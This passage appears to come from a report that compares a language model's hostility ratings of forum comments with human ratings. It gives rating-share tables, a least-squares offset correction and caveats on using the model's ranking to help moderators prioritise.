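| Entropy correlation on the 30 comments | 0.35 | −0.01 to 0.63 |

| Rating | Human share | Model share | Ratio (95% interval) | Correlation across comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 57% | 39% | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 23% | 50% | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) | 0.25 |
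| 4 or 5 | 20% | 11% | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.66) | 0.55 |

We use the model, with the least-squares correction, to estimate how hostile people would find a comment on average. For the forum's overall average, we subtract the offset of 0.30 from the model's average over all comments. This gives a margin of error of 0.08 points, compared with 0.11 from the human ratings alone.

Moderators can use the ranking to decide what to read first, but the top tenth of comments may contain only about half of the most hostile ones. Searching for uncorrected scores of 4 or more is a poor alternative, because it would have found only 3 of the 16 most hostile comments.

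The model's repeated answers shouldn't be treated as a panel, because its JSD is worse than the constant's and 30 comments are too few to show that its uncertainty follows human disagreement. The same 330 comments should be scored again whenever the model or the prompt changes.
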